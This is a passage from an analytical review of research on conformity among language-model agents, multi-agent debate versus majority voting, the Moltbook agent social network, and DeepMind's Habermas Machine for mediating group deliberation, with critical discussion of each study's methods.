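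When ten other participants backed a word, the share of the model's choices going to that word rose by 49 percentage points if the model often used both that word and the alternative itself. If the model had never produced the group's word, the share rose by 30 points when the word was close in meaning to the model's usual choice and did not rise when the meaning was very different. Five participants had almost as much effect as ten.

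This kind of yielding differs from the one Hussain and Nielbo measured. Several words can fit a blank, so a model that switches between them has not necessarily replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could manipulate a model through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

### What reduces conformity

Models are often less likely to conform to their peers' wrong answers when asked to reason before answering. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, with seven peers who all supported the same wrong answer. The models conformed 13.3% of the time when they answered immediately and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned step by step first.

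A dissenting peer reduces conformity less dependably. In Asch's experiments, a single correct ally reduced conformity to about 5%. Hussain and Nielbo also found that one correct peer helped, as the table shows. But when Soffer and colleagues labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or of another, a correct ally could increase conformity. Conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7% without an ally to 21.4% when someone from the other group gave the right answer. Some of the labels were arbitrary, such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green".

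Instructions to stand firm can make a model reject correct answers from other agents, so Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model with a wrong answer accepted a correct one from its peers. On MMLU, the most effective instruction from earlier research preserved 7.9 percentage points more of the model's correct answers but made it accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. Their own instruction, which told the model to judge each case on its merits, had the same drawback, because a model with no other evidence cannot tell a correct peer from an incorrect one.

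Reasoning can supply that evidence. In MMLU's mathematical and physical science subjects, models that reasoned first kept 77.9% of their correct answers, compared with 70.7% without reasoning, and accepted 72.5% of corrections, compared with 62.9%. In subjects that depend on recall, reasoning made no clear difference to either rate.

Whether an agent should listen to its peers depends on how often they are right. Suppose a model alone answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. At the average MMLU rates, a group that was always unanimously right would raise its score to 90, and one that was always unanimously wrong would lower it to 56. If the peers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's own, listening raises the score when the peers are right more than about 56% of the time. This threshold may differ in other settings, since *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that wrong peers misled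 models more effectively than right peers corrected them.

### When debate improves accuracy

Developers have tried to make good use of this mutual influence. In a typical debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. After one or more rounds, they take a majority vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a majority vote on the first answers. They used five agents and seven tests. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could see all the others' answers.

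| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate did better than one agent, but a vote without debate did better still. Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is right 68% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one agent. Agents that have read one another's answers are more likely to share a mistake. People who rely on the same model can lose their independence too.

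Choi and colleagues also showed mathematically why debate may add nothing. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and adds one to that weight whenever it sees another agent give the answer. Suppose an agent's weights are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs. On average three of the five are right, and its expected chance of answering correctly is

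(3 + 5 × 0.6) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

which is what it was before. A particular debate may move the group towards the truth or away from it, but the average over many debates stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The proof assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. If the agent can check answers and gives right ones double weight, three right answers and two wrong ones raise its chance of being right to 9/13, or 69%. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this proof alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues in which debate can beat a vote. That theorem requires at least one agent to offer an answer that fits the truth well, which makes the others more likely to be right in the next round. The two results are compatible because they start from different assumptions.

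Differences between models fit this account. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate gave Qwen2.5-3B little advantage over a vote but consistently helped the newer Qwen3-4B under the same rules. Developers can also make right answers more influential. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate helps on average if agents state how confident they are and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise what they read in a debate, so that they move towards the right answer.

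The conformity and debate results are therefore consistent. When agents can verify an answer, as in mathematics, one agent that finds the correct answer can convince the rest. On questions of pure recall, they can judge an answer by little except how many agents support it, so a wrong majority is likely to win. It is then safer to have the agents answer independently and take a vote, although voting cannot correct a mistake that most of them share.

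### Model groups as stand-ins for human publics

Researchers also use groups of agents to predict how opinion might spread among people. The best test so far is *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which recorded discussions among 2,788 people in the United States. Participants were put in groups of four, and each privately rated their agreement with a statement such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Each then exchanged posts and chat messages with the other three in turn and gave a final private rating.

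The researchers then built a counterpart of each participant from that person's demographic details, initial opinion and first post, and let these agents continue the discussion. The researchers tried this with seven models. The agents' opinions converged much more strongly than those of the people they represented. Training three small models on the human conversations brought convergence closer to the human level, including on topics absent from the training data. However, the agents still did not revise their opinions the way people did.

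Whether a majority belongs to their own group also affects language models less than it affects people. Soffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people conformed to a wrong answer 32% of the time when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when the majority came from their own group and 8% when it came from another. The corresponding averages for the language models were 13.3%, 16.7% and 7.6%. A simulation using these models would probably understate how much group loyalty affects opinion.

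Agreement in a simulated public is poor evidence that a real public would agree. The agents may have followed a majority more readily than people do, or shared a leaning from the start. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by asking the agents for their opinions repeatedly without letting them interact, and by repeating the simulation with other models. The contrast between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 suggests that results depend on the model used. According to *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), studies commonly assume that the prompt controls an agent's behaviour and that the choice of model hardly matters. Even a result that holds across models needs checking against human discussions, because different models can depart from human behaviour in the same way.

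## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the models, wrote the prompts and decided which ones interacted. Moltbook, a website that opened on 28 January 2026, brought together agents belonging to thousands of people and let them post in public on any subject. Several research teams have since searched its records for norms and for signs that the agents influenced one another. Their conclusions conflict, partly because they measured different things and partly because the records do not show why an agent posted what it did.

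### How the site works

Moltbook looks much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in communities called submolts, comment on posts and vote them up or down, and each agent has a score called karma. People are only supposed to watch, but every agent has an owner, who runs OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. The owner can describe the agent's personality in a text file. To register an agent, the owner confirms it by email and with a post on X (formerly Twitter).

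OpenClaw wakes the agent on a regular schedule known as the heartbeat. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, report that the interval was about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February. Each time it wakes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the latest posts and perhaps commenting or posting. All agents therefore kept receiving the same text from Moltbook, on top of anything their owners had written. Owners could also tell an agent at any time what to post.

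Nobody knows how many independent participants the site had. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and traced these agents to about 17,000 human accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues later matched 106,916 X accounts to agents and found that nearly all had only one agent each. Some people could still have owned many agents, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of those matched had a default picture and no description.

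The open database also let people post under any agent's name. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people staged some of the most widely shared posts this way, including one in which an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and hired its creator, Matt Schlicht, and his business partner, Ben Parr. A Meta spokesperson praised their way of connecting agents through an "always-on directory", according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026). Most of the research describes the weeks before the sale.

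### Recurring posts and complaints about spam

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts from the site's first month. They looked for norms in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts.

1. A program turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. A second program sorted each community's posts into clusters of similar posts, 861 in all.
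3. The researchers gave the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster to a language model that acted as judge.
4. The judge decided whether the posts showed a clear norm, answering yes, maybe or no.

The judge answered yes for 406 clusters, and 130 of the 189 communities had at least one of these.

A norm in this sense is only a recurring kind of post. The method does not check whether members keep the pattern going or whether it could have turned out differently, both of which the tests for a norm require. It also sets a low bar, since the average community had four or five clusters and counted as having a norm if just one of them qualified. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of communities with at least ten posts mixed nearly all of them. The two results are compatible because a community can have a recurring format without having a subject of its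 own.

Feng and colleagues checked the judge using a token-trading format called mbc-20. Agents created tokens by posting a short line of code with fixed fields, so a text search can find these posts without interpreting their meaning. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. The researchers split the clusters that the judge had labelled as norms by whether their summaries mentioned token operations. Nearly all posts in the clusters with such summaries contained the code, compared with almost none in the others.

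The judge can therefore identify the topic of a cluster of posts, at least when the format is this distinctive. The check does not show that the judge was right to call a cluster a norm, because it covers only clusters the judge had already accepted. A better test would have people rate a sample of accepted and rejected clusters.

Feng and colleagues identified 160 communities that had nothing to do with tokens, and token posts appeared in 47 of them. In the 160 communities, they found 886 different posts that discussed the token posts' format in ordinary language. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the type of code involved). Among communities that discussed the format, complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 that had received token posts and in 30 of the 60 that had not.

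The complaints suggest that some agents responded to what others were posting, unless annoyed owners had told them to complain. But the dataset contained about 600,000 token posts, roughly 2,000 for every complaint, and nothing indicates that the complaints deterred anyone. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced norms. They looked at votes and at how comments related to what they answered. Downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6% of upvotes, and comments disagreed in 0.01% of cases. Neither measure would include a separate post complaining about spam in general, so some agents could still have objected to the flood.

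### A stable average of very different posts

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether agents became more alike by taking part in Moltbook. They also used embeddings and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for those of unrelated texts. They compared each pair of days in two ways.

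- For centroid similarity, they averaged all of a day's embeddings into one point, the centroid, and compared the centroids of the two days.
- For pairwise similarity, they compared every post from one day with every post from the other and averaged the results.

Suppose agents write about ten unrelated topics, all equally popular every day. The daily averages are then identical, so centroid similarity is 1. But a post from Monday shares its topic with only one in ten of Tuesday's posts, so pairwise similarity is 0.1. If every embedding has length 1, the two measures are linked exactly:

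pairwise similarity = |*c*<sub>1</sub>| × |*c*<sub>2</sub>| × centroid similarity

where |*c*<sub>1</sub>| and |*c*<sub>2</sub>| are the lengths of the two centroids. Posts that point in many directions partly cancel out when averaged, which makes the centroids short and pairwise similarity low.

On Moltbook, centroid similarity came close to 1 within days, while pairwise similarity stayed low. The mix of subjects had settled, but individual posts remained varied. A stable average alone is not evidence of a shared culture, because thousands of agents that never read one another's posts would also produce one if their models and instructions stayed the same.

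How varied the posts appear also depends on which ones are counted. Li, Li and Zhou removed any post whose exact text appeared more than 1,000 times, and their data end on 8 February, the day before the token flood. In the MoltNet data, which include the flood, 57% of all posts use the token format. The finding that posts did not become more uniform therefore applies to ordinary posts in the site's first 12 days.

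Their tests of individual agents are more informative about influence. To see whether agents responded to votes, they divided each agent's posts into consecutive sets of ten and checked whether each set moved towards the highest-scoring posts in the previous set and away from the lowest-scoring ones. The real scores predicted the agents' next posts no better than randomly shuffled scores did. To test for influence between agents, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on, and the results were similar for randomly chosen posts from the same day.

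Feng and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that agents respond strongly to upvotes. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less like their stated personality after their most upvoted post than before it. But agents were drifting away from their stated personalities anyway, and the study did not compare the most upvoted post with a randomly chosen one. The token flood could also have contributed, since trading code does not resemble any agent's stated personality. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a later dataset paper, lists a shift towards upvoted patterns among earlier findings. Li, Li and Zhou tested for such a shift more directly, with a control, and did not find it.

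Agents also had little feedback to learn from. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 54% of posts received no upvotes, and Moltbook's checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts until about 1 March. The result therefore shows that these agents did not adapt under these instructions, but it does not show that they were unable to.

Li, Li and Zhou found no lasting influencers either. They ranked agents each day by how much attention they received, giving more weight to attention from prominent agents. Only a handful stood out on any day, and these changed from day to day. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts. The daily rankings are more convincing evidence of a missing consensus than the unanswered posts, which are weak evidence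 because only 32% of all posts on the site received any comment in the week after 5 February.

### Comments without conversation

Agents on Moltbook rarely talk to the same partner twice, so mutual influence would be surprising. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. They counted 1,151,825 cases of one agent having commented to another, treating each direction separately. Only 18,855 pairs of agents had commented to each other, which gives a reciprocity of 3.3% when both directions of each pair are counted. Feng and colleagues found 2.9%, and Ning Li found 1.1%.

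Zerhoudi and colleagues compare this with 22% on Twitter and 30% to 60% in other online communities. The Twitter figure is for accounts following each other, which takes less effort than writing comments, so the comparison is rough. Their collection also missed some replies to comments, which would make exchanges look rarer than they were. Still, other findings also suggest that agents seldom engaged with one another. In 91% of discussions, the author of the post never commented, and 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to what they answered. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds.

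In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) emphasise the similarities with human communities. In a larger dataset of over 4 million posts, a few accounts and posts again received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded much as it does among people. These patterns are compatible with the low reciprocity, because a feed that favours new and popular posts can produce them even if no two agents ever hold a conversation.

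Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of the behaviour to Moltbook's instructions. They compared archived copies of the instruction files and measured what happened after each change.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on an agent's first day | Actions per new agent on its first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts as a share of that community | 40.5% | 35.7% |
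| About 1 March: upvote whatever you enjoy | Comments with upvotes | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| About 1 March: answer replies to your posts first | Discussions in which the author takes part | 13.1% | 12.7% |

They conclude that hard limits work, while advice has no effect until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. The first row supports the claim about limits. The last two rows fit the claim about explicit steps poorly, because both instructions were in the new checklist and behaviour barely changed, though there were only four days of data. Every agent received each change at the same time, so anything else that happened that week could have affected the results.

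### Telling agents from their owners

Ning Li tried to identify the posts that people had prompted. An agent running only on its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas people prompt agents at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, then classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The shares of accounts in these categories changed considerably between two versions of the paper published five days apart.

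| Version | Accounts classified | Autonomous | Unclear | Human-influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning Li, 7 February | 7,807 with three or more posts | 26.5% | 36.7% | 36.8% |
| Ning Li, 12 February | 9,838 with five or more posts | 15.3% | 29.9% | 54.8% |

The later version covers a longer period and ignores the timing of comments. It still leaves out the 82% of accounts that had posted fewer than five times.

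A more basic problem is that an agent can wake regularly without posting regularly. If an agent posts at random on a fixed share *p* of its heartbeats, the measure equals √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posts on one heartbeat in ten, with no human involvement, scores 0.95, close to the threshold for human influence. The change of schedule on 5 February can also raise the score. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours followed by 80 gaps of exactly half an hour would score 1.17 and count as human-influenced.

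Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, took irregular timing as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study, 99 were irregular, with bursts of activity often less than a second apart, which is faster than any person types. Both readings can be right for different accounts, since either a script or an impatient owner can make the timing irregular.

Ning Li's main check relies on a shutdown in early February, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But the 36.9% seems to come from the earlier classification, and under the later one the overall share would be 54.8%. Elsewhere, the paper states that autonomous agents resumed first. The dates are also doubtful, since the paper counts comments from 2 February, when the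 site was supposedly offline.

The paper also traces the origins of six themes that had attracted wide attention, including claims of consciousness, hostility to humans and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None of the first posts came from an account classified as autonomous, but only four of the six accounts behind them could be classified. Four accounts drawn at random from all classified accounts would have had a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones.

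The case for human involvement holds without the timing evidence. Ning Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Four accounts also wrote 32% of the comments in the first version's data, almost all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator. There is good evidence that people staged some famous posts, but the estimate that 54.8% of agents were under human influence is unreliable.

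### Where a shared format could come from

Together, the studies show that Moltbook had recurring formats, but they give little reason to think that most agents learned them from one another. Agents can come to share a format without interacting if they run on similar models, follow the same instructions or have owners who want the same thing.

| Source | Possible example on Moltbook | Data that would test it |
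|---|---|---|
| Shared training | 62% of agents describe themselves in terms of AI or technology | Posts by the same models with the same prompts but no access to the site |
| Copied instructions | Posts about "my human" | Different checklists for randomly chosen agents |
| Human owners | The staged post about a secret language | Logs of what each owner had asked for before a post |
| Interaction | Complaints about token posts | Records of what each agent had read, with some feeds varied at random |

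Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts contained the phrase "my human". Agents copied it from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today", but it is easy to mistake for a custom because it sounds like their own slang for their owners. Instructions cannot explain everything, since Ning Li found that only about 2.5% of posts matched Moltbook's suggested topics.

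Shared training is harder to assess because only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profiles. Of those, 89% name Claude. If the rest used Claude at a similar rate, much of Moltbook would have been one company's models reading each other's output, but agents that name their model may not be typical.

The token format could have spread in several ways at once. Owners who hoped the tokens would be worth money had a reason to tell their agents to use it, and agents could copy the code from posts they had read. Post times cannot separate these explanations, but records of what agents had read could, especially if the site had hidden token posts from a random half of the agents. Agents that saw the posts should then have adopted the format more often than the others if it spread through interaction, and about as often if owners ordered it.

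The most decisive experiment would be to run several separate copies of the site without owners, each with the same models, instructions and starting posts, much as the convention experiments repeated the same game. If the copies settled on different formats, the differences would have to come from the history of interaction. If they all settled on the same format, training or instructions could be enough to explain it. Switching off votes and replies in some copies would then help show whether the format was a norm.

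## The Habermas Machine, a model that drafts group statements

The best-known language model system for mediating between people is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It reads what the members of a small group think about a political question and drafts a statement that they might all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as they read him, held that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

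### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups usually had five members, who never exchanged messages. They worked through three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in about an hour. Each question took about 15 minutes and went as follows.

1. Each member spent five minutes writing a private opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. The machine turned the opinions into several draft group statements.
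3. The members rated and ranked the drafts, and a voting rule combined their rankings to pick a winner.
4. Each member wrote a private critique of the winner.
5. The machine wrote revised statements using the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and the members ranked these too.
6. The members chose between the first winner and the revised winner.

The members knew that an algorithm had written the statements. The researchers describe the machine as a caucus mediator because professional mediators use the word "caucus" for a private meeting with one party.

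### How the machine chooses a draft

The Habermas Machine selects each draft it shows the group through a simulated election. One model writes 16 candidate statements. A second, called the reward model, reads each member's opinion and any critique, and predicts how that person would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees only the winner.

The researchers trained the reward model on rankings by earlier participants. It gives every candidate statement a score for each member. The chance that a member prefers one candidate to another is calculated from the two scores, with the same formula that gave an agent's chance of saying one word rather than another, and with the temperature set to 1. If one statement scores a point higher than another, the member should prefer it about 73% of the time.

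Suppose three people are discussing the voting age and there are three candidate statements. A would lower the age now, B would keep it at 18, and C would try 16 in local elections first. The reward model predicts these rankings.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | A | C | B |
| Tom | B | C | A |
| Grace | C | A | B |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a tie. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Tom and Grace prefer C to A, and Priya and Grace prefer C to B. C wins both comparisons by two to one, so the machine would show C.

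In larger groups, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method rates each chain of wins by its weakest link. The weakest link in the chain from A through B to C has 5 votes, while C's direct win over A has only 4, so A ranks above C. By the same reasoning, A ranks above B, so A wins.

The method also stops similar statements from splitting the vote, which matters when a model may write the same idea several times. If four of seven people want a compromise and the model drafts it in two versions, a count of first choices could split their votes two and two. A rival statement with three votes would then win. In head-to-head comparisons, each version of the compromise still beats the rival by four to three.

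The developers also tested the machine with parts removed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own later assessment, reports that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. The other members compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine, and this time there were no critiques.

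Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human one 56% of the time. A statistical model of the same choices estimated the probability at 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.4%. The whole interval lies above 50%, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A group of 155 raters who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no difference in whether the statements were fair summaries or included the minority's view. The paper's opening summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

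The mediators were not professionals, so the experiment does not show how the machine compares with a skilled mediator. The researchers put more weight on the machine's speed. It wrote a statement in seconds, while people needed several minutes.

### Critiques and changes of view

The main experiments had 1,692 participants in 349 groups. In the final vote, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time, depending on the cohort. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it. To check this, the researchers had 50 more groups write critiques and then rank statements drafted with and without those critiques. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the critiques did improve the text.

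The members' own views also changed. Before and after the session, they rated how much they agreed with a position on each question (for example, "Taxes are too high"). The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and an evenly divided group scores 0.

| Cohort | Average change in group agreement | Standard error |
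|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine, first cohort | +8.6 points | 1.9 |
| Habermas Machine, second cohort | +9.3 points | 1.5 |
| Habermas Machine, third cohort | +5.9 points | 1.9 |
| Members only rated one another's opinions | −0.5 points | 1 |

In a group of five, the score rises by 40 points when one person switches from the minority to the majority. An average rise of eight points therefore equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

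The last row of the table comes from 75 groups that had no mediator. The difference between them and the groups with the machine was statistically significant, so seeing other people's opinions does not by itself explain the convergence. People in the groups without a mediator only read and rated one another's written opinions, though the paper's summary describes this as directly exchanging views, so the experiment does not show that the machine brings people closer together than a conversation would.

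In an exploratory analysis of the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, views converged to a similar extent. The convergence may come from the process of collecting private opinions and presenting a shared draft, whether a person or the machine writes it.

### How much weight the minority gets

Members disagreed at the start of 77% of the discussions in the main experiments. Views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. By the end, the majority had grown in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the cohort, and the minority had grown in 20% to 26%.

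To find out whether the statements themselves favoured the majority, the researchers turned every text into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that other researchers used to compare posts on Moltbook. For each question, they drew a line from the embedding of a sentence that rejects the position to that of a sentence that supports it. They then measured where each opinion and each group statement fell along the line, and estimated the minority's weight *w* in

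statement = *w* × minority opinions + (1 − *w*) × majority opinions

The minority made up 29% of members on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 (standard error 0.03) in the revised ones. If the majority sits at 1 on the line and the minority at 0, the first statement falls at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64. By writing critiques, dissenters gained somewhat more influence than their numbers alone would have given them.

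This measure is coarse. An opinion's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly members said they agreed. The measure also shows which side a text is on but not its reasons, so a revised statement could move towards the minority's position without mentioning the argument they cared about most.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform and were not a representative sample. For a final test, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony.

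Group agreement rose much as it had before. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this for five of the nine.

| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | strong |
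| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | weaker |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but chance could explain this.

The analysis was exploratory and tested nine questions, so one or more of the weaker results could easily be due to chance. All the groups in the assembly used the machine, so its effect cannot be separated from the effect of spending a quarter of an hour thinking about a question.

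### The machine since 2024

The Habermas Machine's models are now outdated. The drafting model was a version of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, and the reward model was a much smaller version. The pair still outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model without special training for the task. The developers credit the training on people's rankings. A current model with the same training would probably write better statements, so the 56% figure is a poor guide to how machines and people compare as mediators today. A better model would still leave open the question of what it means when people endorse a statement.

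Palomo Hernández wrote in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (October 2025) that the machine was not available to the public and that only its designers had tested it. Later projects have tended to change the design. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (November 2026) has a model facilitate live discussions, while *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because mediated discussions still take up participants' time. Neither project tests whether the 2024 results would replicate.

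People may also be less keen on using AI in deliberation than the participants were. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the machine's results with less favourable responses from a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, but the survey did not show them any AI output.

The developers hope above all to involve far more people. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions. But a view held by one person at each table might be left out of all the tables' statements, even though 100 people share it. The experiments with groups of five cannot show how often this would happen.

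### What people endorse in a statement

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people can endorse a text without understanding one another any better. The machine might find a compromise in wording but leave the underlying conflict unchanged. The 2024 study reported how much members agreed, but not whether they came to respect or trust those who disagreed with them.

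The study's survey suggests that people can accept a group statement without changing their minds. In 60.3% of cases, participants said that their view had not changed. In 66.6%, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written at the start. Participants must therefore have given both answers in at least 27% of cases. They may have found their view better expressed in the group statement, or accepted wording vague enough to fit several views.

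In reply, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it, so finding it does not require mutual understanding. They add that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. This is only mild evidence of better understanding, because people can feel that they understand their opponents without being able to explain those opponents' reasons. Sætra is right that the study established no more than acceptance.

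### Whether agreement is the right aim

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can be useful in deliberation but doubts that it should take the form of a consensus generator. Volpe questions what kind of agreement such a generator produces, whether it includes people's moral outlooks, and what idea of rationality it assumes. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, add that the machine's name is misleading. On their reading, Habermas thought that discussion requires people to be open to agreement, but he did not make consensus its goal. Palomo Hernández concludes that with a machine built to produce agreement, every lasting disagreement counts as a failure, even though people can deliberate well and remain divided.

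The developers answer that a group statement can set out a disagreement and so provide an agenda for the next discussion. They also stress that the statement is only a proposal, which members can reject. Members were free to give every draft a low rating, so Palomo Hernández goes too far in claiming that the machine makes agreement necessary.

The developers' first answer describes what such a system could do, but the one they tested picks the candidate statement with the best predicted rankings. A sharp account of a dispute therefore reaches the group only if members are likely to prefer it to a softer one. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that maximising endorsement in very large groups might lead to short, bland statements. Some other systems return several statements, which avoids the pressure to find a single text.

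### Mediation without conversation

For each question, members write twice and judge drafts twice, and nobody has to answer anyone else's argument. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call this "deliberation without citizens". Sætra argues that the most useful democratic work often happens through friction between people, because it brings out the values behind their positions.

Because participants write privately, they can say what they think without worrying about how the others will react, and a confident speaker cannot dominate the discussion. Tessler and colleagues concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity may suffer, and that a policy people support in principle can fail if they do not trust one another enough to carry it out. This may matter little to a school board that needs an agreed text, but two communities in conflict may need direct contact with each other more than they need a text.

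### Who chooses the questions and the voting rule

Palomo Hernández regards the machine's design as a series of political choices that its developers present as neutral. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions from 175 examples that the researchers had written, and they removed any questions that might provoke offensive comments. This gave the researchers control of the agenda. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a group could easily use the machine with its own questions.

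The voting rule is a more basic choice. Suppose the reward model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly three members will agree with each of two statements.

| Statement | First member | Second member | Third member | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5.3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Statement A has the higher average. It also wins under the Schulze method, because two of the three members prefer it. B would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied member. Each rule is fair in some sense, and no experiment can determine which one a group ought to use.

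Palomo Hernández also calls the machine utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction. This is true of a 2022 predecessor that used averages, but the 2024 version uses rankings, which ignore how strongly people feel. Tessler and colleagues explain that strength of feeling is hard to compare between people and easy to exaggerate.

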